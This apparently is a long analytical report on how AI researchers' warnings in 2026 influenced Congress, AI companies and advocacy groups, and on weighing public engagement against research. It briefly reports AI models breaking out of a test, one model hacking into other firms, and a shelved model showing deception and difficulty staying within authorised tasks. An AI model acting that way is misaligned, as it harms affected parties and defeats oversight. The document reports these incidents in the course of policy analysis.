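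The lawmakers put more emphasis on the incidents in their stated reasons. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders that rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Hawley also planned to investigate OpenAI's incident, according to LaCasse. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies cited both "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts". The allies included the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety.

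The incidents probably made the danger believable, and the resignation gave politicians an occasion to talk about it. Coxon's thread might have had no more effect than Sharma's if no model had broken out of a test. Hawley would probably still have investigated OpenAI if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic, but with less publicity.

Some of the activity was also less new than it looked. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a vote on a bill they had introduced in September 2025. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, was promoting an existing bill to require AI systems to have a "kill switch". One of the new groups was a caucus for small AI businesses, although it promised to work on federal rules.

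### The Senate bill

The most serious attempt at a law was a bill that Cruz was negotiating with the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September, two days after the resignation, that they might introduce it as early as the following week.

LaCasse wrote that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. Some reports made the bill sound more settled than it was. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported the next day that the senators were still debating that duty, which would require companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions.

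Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) contradicts both impressions. The bill still had no published text on 15 September. Aides said it built on legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had advanced in the previous Congress, so Coxon may have sped it up but did not inspire it. Thune was unsure whether it would get "any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote.

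The talks then lost pace about as quickly as they had gained it:

- 11 September: Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had raised concerns in public. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak.
- 16 September: Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the window for action before the November elections "essentially shut".
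- 29 September: The talks were at a standstill, as Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, learned from Cruz and Klobuchar. Cruz said they did not yet have bipartisan agreement.

Senator John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill calling for a kill switch that the companies themselves would control. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill immediately unless a senator objects. The bill did not become law.

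The main proposal in the House was the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, so the resignation can't have caused it. The bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and say whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which put off some safety advocates and Democrats. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, supported overriding state laws but told reporters he would look to a House committee for AI legislation, not to Obernolte, according to the Miami Herald.

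Kingdon's theory only partly describes these weeks. A window opened, and several legislators had proposals ready, but the political conditions were missing. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and then the president's signature. Coxon had persuaded many people, but not Trump or Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, who could each stop any bill. On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China.

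### Opposition and the charge of regulatory capture

Parts of the AI industry had organised against state rules well before the summer of 2026. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the political spending group Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law. The group had more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safety rules.

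The opponents' main aim was a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. Senator Markey's office noted that the Senate had rejected this idea by 99 votes to 1 in the summer of 2025, and that Trump later endorsed it. Cruz promised in September 2025 to revive it. So when he called AI "scary as hell" a year later, he already had another reason to want a federal bill. Both fear and this older aim may have motivated him, so Coxon may deserve only part of the credit for Cruz's interest in legislation.

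Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI say the companies exaggerate the danger to invite regulation that would benefit them as the dominant firms, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A rule can benefit dominant firms if smaller companies struggle to afford compliance. If complying cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend half.

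The existing laws mostly avoid this problem. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so they affect the leading companies but not start-ups. A federal law overriding state laws would be a likelier form of capture, because companies could then replace several strict laws with one weak one. That is why Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate to let states add to any federal standard.

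The companies' records on bills are mixed. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, and the company opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. By September 2026 it was asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which carries fines. But Punchbowl News reported, according to Newsquawk's summary *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, that disagreements with Anthropic were holding up the Senate bill. Anthropic wanted to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

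This account is second-hand, and Anthropic may have objected only to the form of the power. In November Amodei proposed letting the government block risky training and require outside tests, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". That seems an unlikely motive, since Anthropic trains some of the most capable models and would be among the first companies affected. The record fits better with a more modest suspicion, that companies support regulation in general but resist some of the clauses that would restrict them most.

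### What the companies did

Several company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, but most had moved in that direction before Coxon resigned. Amodei published his call, "We Must Pace the Frontier", four days after the thread. In June, his company had asked for a way to pause development, and in July he had signed the employees' letter, which his title echoes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had publicly supported a voluntary slowdown and binding rules two days before the thread. Coxon's resignation may have affected when Amodei spoke, but he evidently held the view already.

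On 9 September, the day after the thread, OpenAI's head of global affairs published a four-part plan for AI safety rules, and the company emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now". OpenAI could have chosen the date because of Coxon, but it probably didn't draw up the whole plan overnight.

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work. Nolan writes that they paused training partly in response to the July letter, but Altman said the hacking incident had forced OpenAI to pause. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) describes a narrower pause, in some evaluations, while both companies added monitoring and other safeguards. Altman's explanation deserves the most weight because he was involved in the decision, and a company whose model has just broken into other firms has good reason to pause whether or not its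 employees write a letter.

OpenAI's pause was short. On 28 August, a month after the letter, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

A month later, Reuters relayed a report of a more costly decision by OpenAI, which had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's stated reason was that the model had fallen short of its standards in safety tests. The problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The warnings could have influenced how strictly the company applied its standards, since releasing a deceptive model that autumn would have been unusually embarrassing. But that is a guess, and the incidents would have had the same effect.

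The leading companies also voluntarily agreed to give outsiders more information about their most advanced work. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies called this progress, but said that this openness goes "only as far as tech companies will allow".

Opposition to data centres may have restrained AI development more than anything researchers asked for. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to a count cited by Lichtenberg. Most opponents were worried about things like electricity bills. Companies may build some of the centres elsewhere, so the effect on the pace of AI is unknown.

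### How much the warnings contributed

The researchers' warnings deserve more credit for drawing attention than for producing rules. The 2023 letters achieved more with governments than the 2026 warnings had by December of that year, even though the later warnings were larger and better informed.

| Outcome | After the 2023 letters | After the warnings of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Strong effect in Britain, where the prime minister quoted the statement, and a weaker one in the United States | Strong effect, though probably not without the incidents |
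| Promises | Moderate effect, through the summits at which companies promised safety plans | Weak to moderate effect, mainly on when leaders spoke |
| Binding rules | Weak and indirect effect on laws passed two years later | No federal law by early December |
| What companies do | No pause, but some effect on the safety plans they publish | Weak effect, since incidents and test results better explain the pauses and the shelved model |

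The comparison is slightly unfair to the 2026 warnings, because California's law came two years after the 2023 letters, whereas Coxon resigned only three months before December 2026. A similar tally in December 2023 would have included an executive order that is no longer in effect, but none of the laws that exist now.

The warnings of 2023 also asked for things that were easier to grant. Sunak could call a summit and found an institute on his own authority. By 2026 the obvious voluntary measures already existed, and most of what remained was legislation that would place a heavy burden on somebody. Sceptics could argue that the 2023 letters only seem effective because governments granted the researchers' easiest requests. The record supports them on the pause, which no government came close to ordering, but less so on SB 53, which companies must obey.

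### The position in December 2026

Democrats, who won control of Congress in the November elections, argue that the rapid growth of AI demands action, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). The warnings are only one reason for their position. Democrats had already introduced a wave of AI bills by early June, before the employees' letter. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) linked those bills to voters' worries about jobs, their communities and national security.

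The new Congress meets in January. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), the bills waiting in committee include some on kill switches, and Senator Bernie Sanders is still calling for a pause on advanced AI. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes Senate Democrats debating how best to set limits on AI quickly. They will need Republican support to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill Congress passes.

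The House can create a select committee without the approval of the Senate or the president. Lieu and another Democrat, Bill Foster, had been pushing for one with subpoena power, and their party's leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was reportedly open to it. Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI may resist losing some of their authority. If created, the select committee could demand the companies' internal estimates of the risk and test Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in public than in private.

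## Choosing between public engagement and technical or policy work

Other people are already warning the public about AI, so a researcher who worries about it is usually deciding only whether to add another warning. The choice therefore depends on marginal value, the good done by one more hour or dollar spent on an activity. A twentieth open letter may achieve almost nothing even if the first achieved a great deal.

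For any activity, the sum is:

Value of one more hour = (chance that it changes a decision × risk that the decision removes) − expected harm

The decision could be a vote in Congress or a company's choice not to release a model, but it counts only if it would otherwise have gone the other way. An hour spent telling a senator what ten other researchers have already said therefore does little good. The expected harm is the chance that the hour makes matters worse, multiplied by how much worse it makes them. Research and policy advice can also do harm. A safety method may make models more useful and so speed up their development, and an adviser may help pass a weak law that overrides stricter ones.

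### Three researchers, with invented numbers

Nobody knows the real values, so every number here is made up. The table compares three ways for a well-known professor and a junior researcher to spend 100 hours. The last three columns are in millionths of a percentage point of the risk of catastrophe.

| Person and activity | Chance of changing a decision | Risk it removes, in points | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
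|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor: public engagement | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Professor: policy advice | 1 in 5,000 | 0.03 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Professor: research | 1 in 25,000 | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Junior: public engagement | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Junior: policy advice | 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Junior: research | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

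These values are tiny because one person can have only a tiny effect on a worldwide risk. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a net value of 7 is equivalent to saving 560 lives.

The professor does best by speaking in public, but a higher expected harm could easily change that. If the expected harm is 6 instead of 3, the net value of public engagement falls to 4 and policy advice is better. The professor should therefore think hard about whether the warning makes AI sound like something a rival government must have first.

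For the junior researcher, the size of the audience matters most. Assuming that benefit and harm grow in proportion to the audience, it would have to be about twelve times larger for public engagement to be more valuable than research. Few people can achieve that by trying harder, but a junior researcher might if they help a famous researcher write a speech or have seen a serious incident at first hand.

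The company employee faces a single choice, so it makes more sense to compare whole courses of action over, say, two years. Suppose that resigning and warning the public has a 1 in 500 chance of changing a decision, and that the change would remove 0.1 points of risk. In the same units as before, the expected benefit is 200, or 140 after subtracting an expected harm of 60. Suppose also that staying and quietly doing safety work is worth 80, counting only what the employee achieves beyond what a replacement would and subtracting the harm from helping the company build stronger models sooner.

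Resigning is better than staying unless few people notice. If the chance of changing a decision is 1 in 1,000, the net value of resigning falls to 40 and staying is better. Attention is very hard to predict. Mrinank Sharma's similar warning on leaving Anthropic got a tiny fraction of the attention that Jacob Coxon's did.

The employee could also speak out and stay. If a warning from a current employee does half as much good and half as much harm as a resignation, it is worth 70. Staying and speaking out is then better than resigning only if the employee's work inside the company keeps more than seven-eighths of its value, which depends on how the company treats staff who criticise it.

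### What the sum leaves out

The benefits of public engagement are extremely uneven, even for the same team. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, has made two videos about AI with more than a million views each. Yet it found that on most days after the second came out, more people watched the first. When a few successes account for most of the benefit, a researcher who has given ten talks without result has learned little about whether an eleventh is worthwhile. It makes sense to try something that takes little time, such as writing a newspaper article, before giving up a research career.

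The activities also depend on one another. If a law needs both public concern and a good bill, an extra hour of work helps most when spent on whichever is less likely to be in place. A warning without a proposal may be wasted, as in September 2026, when senators wanted to act but had no agreed text. Warnings would be worth more in a country with good draft laws and an indifferent public.

Research also gives a person the standing to be heard. Geoffrey Hinton's warning made news because he had worked on neural networks for decades, and it would have had less effect if he had been a young campaigner. The table therefore understates the value of the junior researcher's work, some of which will make later warnings more credible. This benefit is lost if the important decisions come before the researcher is well known.

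### MIRI's move from research to communication

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did mainly technical research for most of its history, but in 2023 it made policy and communication its priorities. MIRI explained in its 2024 strategy update that it no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time. Nate Soares had written in December 2020 that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed".

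The public had also been more receptive than MIRI expected. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote an article in *Time* calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited web page for a week. Later that year Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, opened an AI forum by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

MIRI considered the policy efforts in its new plan "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. A judgement about marginal value like this one can favour an activity with a tiny chance of success if the alternatives are worse.

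In its communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Until those powers are willing, it asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects. It addresses policymakers, their advisers and the public, but leaves protests and demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to other groups.

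MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025* records how quickly its spending changed:

| Spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25 million | $1.76 million |
| Outreach | $1.76 million | $3.80 million |
| Total, including administration and fundraising | $6.48 million | $7.66 million |

Outreach grew from 27% of MIRI's spending to 50%, and advertising alone rose from $250 to about $350,000. The shift away from technical research was probably larger than the increase in outreach's share, because MIRI counts most of its work on treaties and verification as research.

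Much of the outreach money went into *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. According to MIRI (2025), interviews with them had millions of views, and several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026. The warning came with a policy proposal, a draft treaty that MIRI's researchers published alongside the book and later developed into a fuller international agreement.

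National opinion hardly moved between YouGov's polls before and after the book. But MIRI's main audience is policymakers, and there is little evidence of how the book affected them apart from MIRI's own account of its meetings. In December 2025, MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence.

Donors were easier to convince. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $3.4 million in December 2025, against a goal of $6 million, and then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Since MIRI said in 2024 that its main obstacle was a shortage of staff, another donation may now help it less than hiring a talented writer would.

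Lisa Thiergart, then on MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought MIRI had more to contribute through research, particularly on safety standards, and that regulators and company decision-makers needed stronger technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. She also expected influencing companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years. Events have partly supported her. California and New York passed laws within two years, but neither law stops a company from training any model.

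A reader of the update questioned MIRI's pessimism about research. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to the alignment problem, many with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that it could not be solved. Physicists had likewise searched for the ether for decades before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. Another reader worried that if alignment research seemed to make progress, MIRI would lose the credibility to warn about anything else. A MIRI employee replied that people should trust MIRI less if it turned out to be wrong.

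The book's argument is also disputed. Kraus (2025) reviewed it for the website Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, and 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists critiques by writers including the philosopher Will MacAskill. A warning of near-certain disaster attracts notice, but it gives critics more to dispute than a warning of a 10% risk.

MIRI's decision to turn to communication is a poor guide for researchers whose work is going well, because they would give up more than MIRI did. MIRI says it had been scaling back its alignment research since late 2020, more than two years before it made the change, and estimates that it gave up very little.

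### The case for staying

Safety researchers inside a company can sometimes change its decisions without persuading anyone outside it. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests that a public campaigner could not have designed and run.

People who leave AI companies also lose access to evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) recalled in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence in the company and partly to speak more freely. He told senators that METR, which evaluates AI models, had been able to investigate only one of OpenAI's incidents and had only six days on the company's premises. He also twice quoted a public statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher. His warning therefore relied partly on an insider who was willing to speak.

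Insiders who speak out and stay have a different problem, because people ask why they are still there. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November 2026 that building AI as fast as possible would carry roughly an even chance of an AI takeover. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, argued that his seat on the board undermined his message. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, similarly complained that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had mentioned the possibility of human extinction as if it were "a fun little factoid".

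This criticism gives listeners a reason to doubt the speaker's sincerity, but it doesn't show that resigning would do more good. Hubinger's public support made Coxon's claims more believable because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic.

The answer also depends on how soon the crucial decisions will come. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks that AI vastly more capable than humans could arrive by early 2028 and that most non-technical people working on AI safety have plans that will produce results too late. Jurkovic advises them to press companies to slow down without waiting for the government, or to lobby California, and to turn to Washington if a far worse incident occurs. Jurkovic thinks technical researchers should mostly measure AI progress and investigate incidents to make a pause possible, while some continue working on alignment in case there is no pause.

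If Jurkovic is right, the junior researcher's answer changes. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the crucial decisions come before the research is finished. The benefit of the research then falls from 1 to 0.4 and its net value from 0.8 to 0.2, which makes policy advice, at 0.25, slightly better. If advanced AI takes another fifteen years, research and slow public education both become more attractive.

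Even when the deadline is short, reaching a small audience may be more useful than reaching a mass one. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that research is no longer the bottleneck, but argues that the beliefs of about 100 to 1,000 people will determine whether governments act. Convincing them may require private conversations more than interviews.

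### The cost-effectiveness of AI safety videos

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to replace such guesses with data. In 2025 they compared video channels about AI safety for Manifund, a website that funds projects. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, explains the method. They multiplied the number of views by each video's length and the share of it that people watched, and then by three weights:

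- how influential the audience is, with an average person counting as 1
- how well the video conveys its message, compared with videos by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber
- how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, from −1 to 1

The measure is "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar, with unpaid work counted as a cost. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 per dollar. A dollar spent promoting a YouTube video buys about 8 ordinary viewer-minutes, and a Super Bowl advertisement would provide about 24 per dollar after an adjustment for its audience.

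The results depend heavily on the weights. Miles's videos had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes at an estimated cost of $1 million, or 32 per dollar. Abramovitch multiplies this by a combined weight of 12 to get about 380. The weight is high partly because everyone in an informal survey of about 50 people thought of Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. The survey probably overrepresented people already interested in the subject, who may remember Miles simply because he was early.

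The data were also unreliable. In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, one video maker recalculated his score as 389 instead of 18. He said that Abramovitch had undercounted his viewing time by a factor of ten and that his costs were $8,000, not $24,000. Abramovitch replied that the cost should be $26,000, because unpaid weeks also count. With the video maker's viewing figures and Abramovitch's cost, the score would be about 120, still more than six times the published one.

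Other estimates of the value of viewing are just as uncertain. 80,000 Hours thinks an hour watching its videos may be worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour reading its website. Even at the bottom of this range, it found the videos cheap compared with its other programmes. That finding is more useful than a precise score because it holds across the whole range.

But neither estimate measures a reduction in risk. Abramovitch acknowledges that he measured the average value of a dollar, not the value of the next one. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, another forum post, argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to make people act. Watching a video completes the first step from a warning to a lower risk, and perhaps the second, but no one knows how many viewer-minutes it takes to change a vote.

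### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, goes directly to legislators. It began writing to British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. In meetings, its staff explain the risk of extinction and ask the parliamentarians to support a short statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025.

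By May 2026, 125 had signed, of whom 93 sat at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which lgonza co-wrote, reports that about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. It compares the campaign with eight others, including these:

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per year | Staff working on Parliament |
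|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 3 |
| The People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3 to 5 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1 to 2 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10 to 20 |

ControlAI used less than two weeks of its parliamentary team's time for each politician who gave support, or five to eight weeks if we count all of its 9 to 15 employees, some of whom were doing other work. Either way, that is little time, and the subject was new to most of the politicians. But ControlAI's results are closer to Zero Hour's after adjusting for staff numbers. Per member of parliamentary staff, ControlAI gained about 31 supporters a year and Zero Hour gained between 22 and 45, although Zero Hour also had tens of thousands of registered supporters to help.

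lgonza and the co-author disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and that ControlAI could comment on their draft. They also chose campaigns that were already well known. More importantly, a signature costs a politician little. The Big Ask ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008, which set binding limits on emissions. ControlAI's work had led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the comparison appeared.

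British records from the end of 2024 and 2025 list at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers draft most British laws and control much of Parliament's time, so ControlAI's 125 supporters, mostly backbenchers, may have less influence than one would expect from their number.

ControlAI has since expanded, and says in *Superintelligent AI* that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries and has more than 30 supporters in Canada. Success in Washington would matter more than in London, because the leading companies are American. ControlAI had briefed over 100 members of Congress and their staff, but meeting with an aide is still far from securing a member's vote.

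The record suggests that a researcher can reliably win attention and a signature by spending a few hours helping with a briefing. These early steps are less certain with a newspaper article. The last steps are as uncertain after a briefing as after any other warning.

### Personal costs

Public work takes time, and the people best at it run out of it first. In 2024, MIRI described Yudkowsky's time, energy and endurance as a bottleneck and looked for other spokespeople. An interview may last an hour, but a scientist who becomes well known then has to deal with requests, critics and abuse.

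Many scientists also fear that public engagement will damage their reputation. The "Sagan effect" is the belief that a scientist popular with the public must be a poor researcher. It is named after Carl Sagan, who published hundreds of papers but was refused tenure at Harvard in 1968. In 1992 members of the US National Academy of Sciences voted against admitting him, and some of his supporters blamed his fame.

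Larger studies are more reassuring. In 2008 Pablo Jensen and colleagues examined the records of several thousand researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Those who gave public talks, appeared in the media or otherwise worked with people outside science published more academic work. Their outreach had almost no effect, good or bad, on their careers.

This doesn't show that outreach makes people better scientists, since energetic people may do more of everything. Also, most of these researchers were explaining science rather than giving warnings, which can anger an employer or a funder. Clair Patterson lost research contracts after he challenged the lead industry. Most experiments suggest that listeners forgive a scientist for recommending a policy, but these experiments don't measure what colleagues or managers think.

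Company employees also face legal limits on what they can say. In 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take their shares. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply, and California's protection for whistleblowers mainly covers people who report a danger to the authorities or within the company, so someone who posts the same information online has less protection.

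A researcher who speaks bluntly can also lose access to decision-makers. MIRI accepts that some of them may ignore it or stop inviting it for a while, but hopes to keep a reputation for honesty. An organisation with two years of savings can more easily wait for that reputation to help than a junior researcher on a one-year contract can. In a comparison of how much each kind of work lowers risk, these losses count only if they reduce what the researcher can do later, but someone with a family to support may reasonably give them more weight.

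### The duty of candour

Some people think researchers have a duty to tell the public the truth about a danger whether or not doing so reduces the danger, just as a doctor tells a patient about an incurable illness. AI companies may be exposing everyone to a risk that nobody else agreed to, and people cannot accept or refuse a risk if those who understand it keep quiet.

MIRI says it is simply telling the truth as it knows it, but its published reasons are mainly about what works. It notes that many other groups already take the diplomatic approach, and it believes that audiences notice manipulation and that only the full message can win measures as drastic as a worldwide halt. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares also cite encouraging reactions from officials and national security professionals.

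This argument depends on the evidence. Messages about extinction came last in both tests that compared messages for the general public, so a campaigner who cares only about results might talk about jobs instead. Officials may respond differently, but nobody has tested them in the same way. A researcher who thinks candour is a duty would mention extinction regardless of how the audience responds.

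The duty not to mislead is easier to defend than a duty to volunteer every warning. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 10% should not tell a journalist that it is negligible. Someone who fears extinction can honestly campaign about jobs if they care about jobs and answer truthfully when asked what worries them most. Nobody has a duty to publish instructions for misusing a model, or to repeat a frightening claim that might interest a terrorist.

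Candour includes saying how uncertain a forecast is, which can make a warning easier to miss. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that misaligned AI would kill, enslave or otherwise seriously harm ordinary people within a year at "maybe 20%". Wennerberg complained that such a grave warning was buried in dry qualifications. Shlegeris could have given the number first and the reasons for doubt right after it without being less accurate. If his estimate fell to 2%, candour would also require him to say so just as clearly.

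A researcher who accepts this duty still has to decide how to spend their time. A professor can publish one clear statement, answer questions honestly and go back to the laboratory. The marginal-value calculation then helps the professor decide how many more hours to give to public work, and whatever they say in those hours must still be candid.

The duty to speak publicly is strongest for people who build the systems, because they help create the risk and know things outsiders cannot find out. Confidentiality may prevent them from describing a particular model, but it rarely prevents them from giving their own estimate of the danger, as Hubinger did while working at Anthropic.
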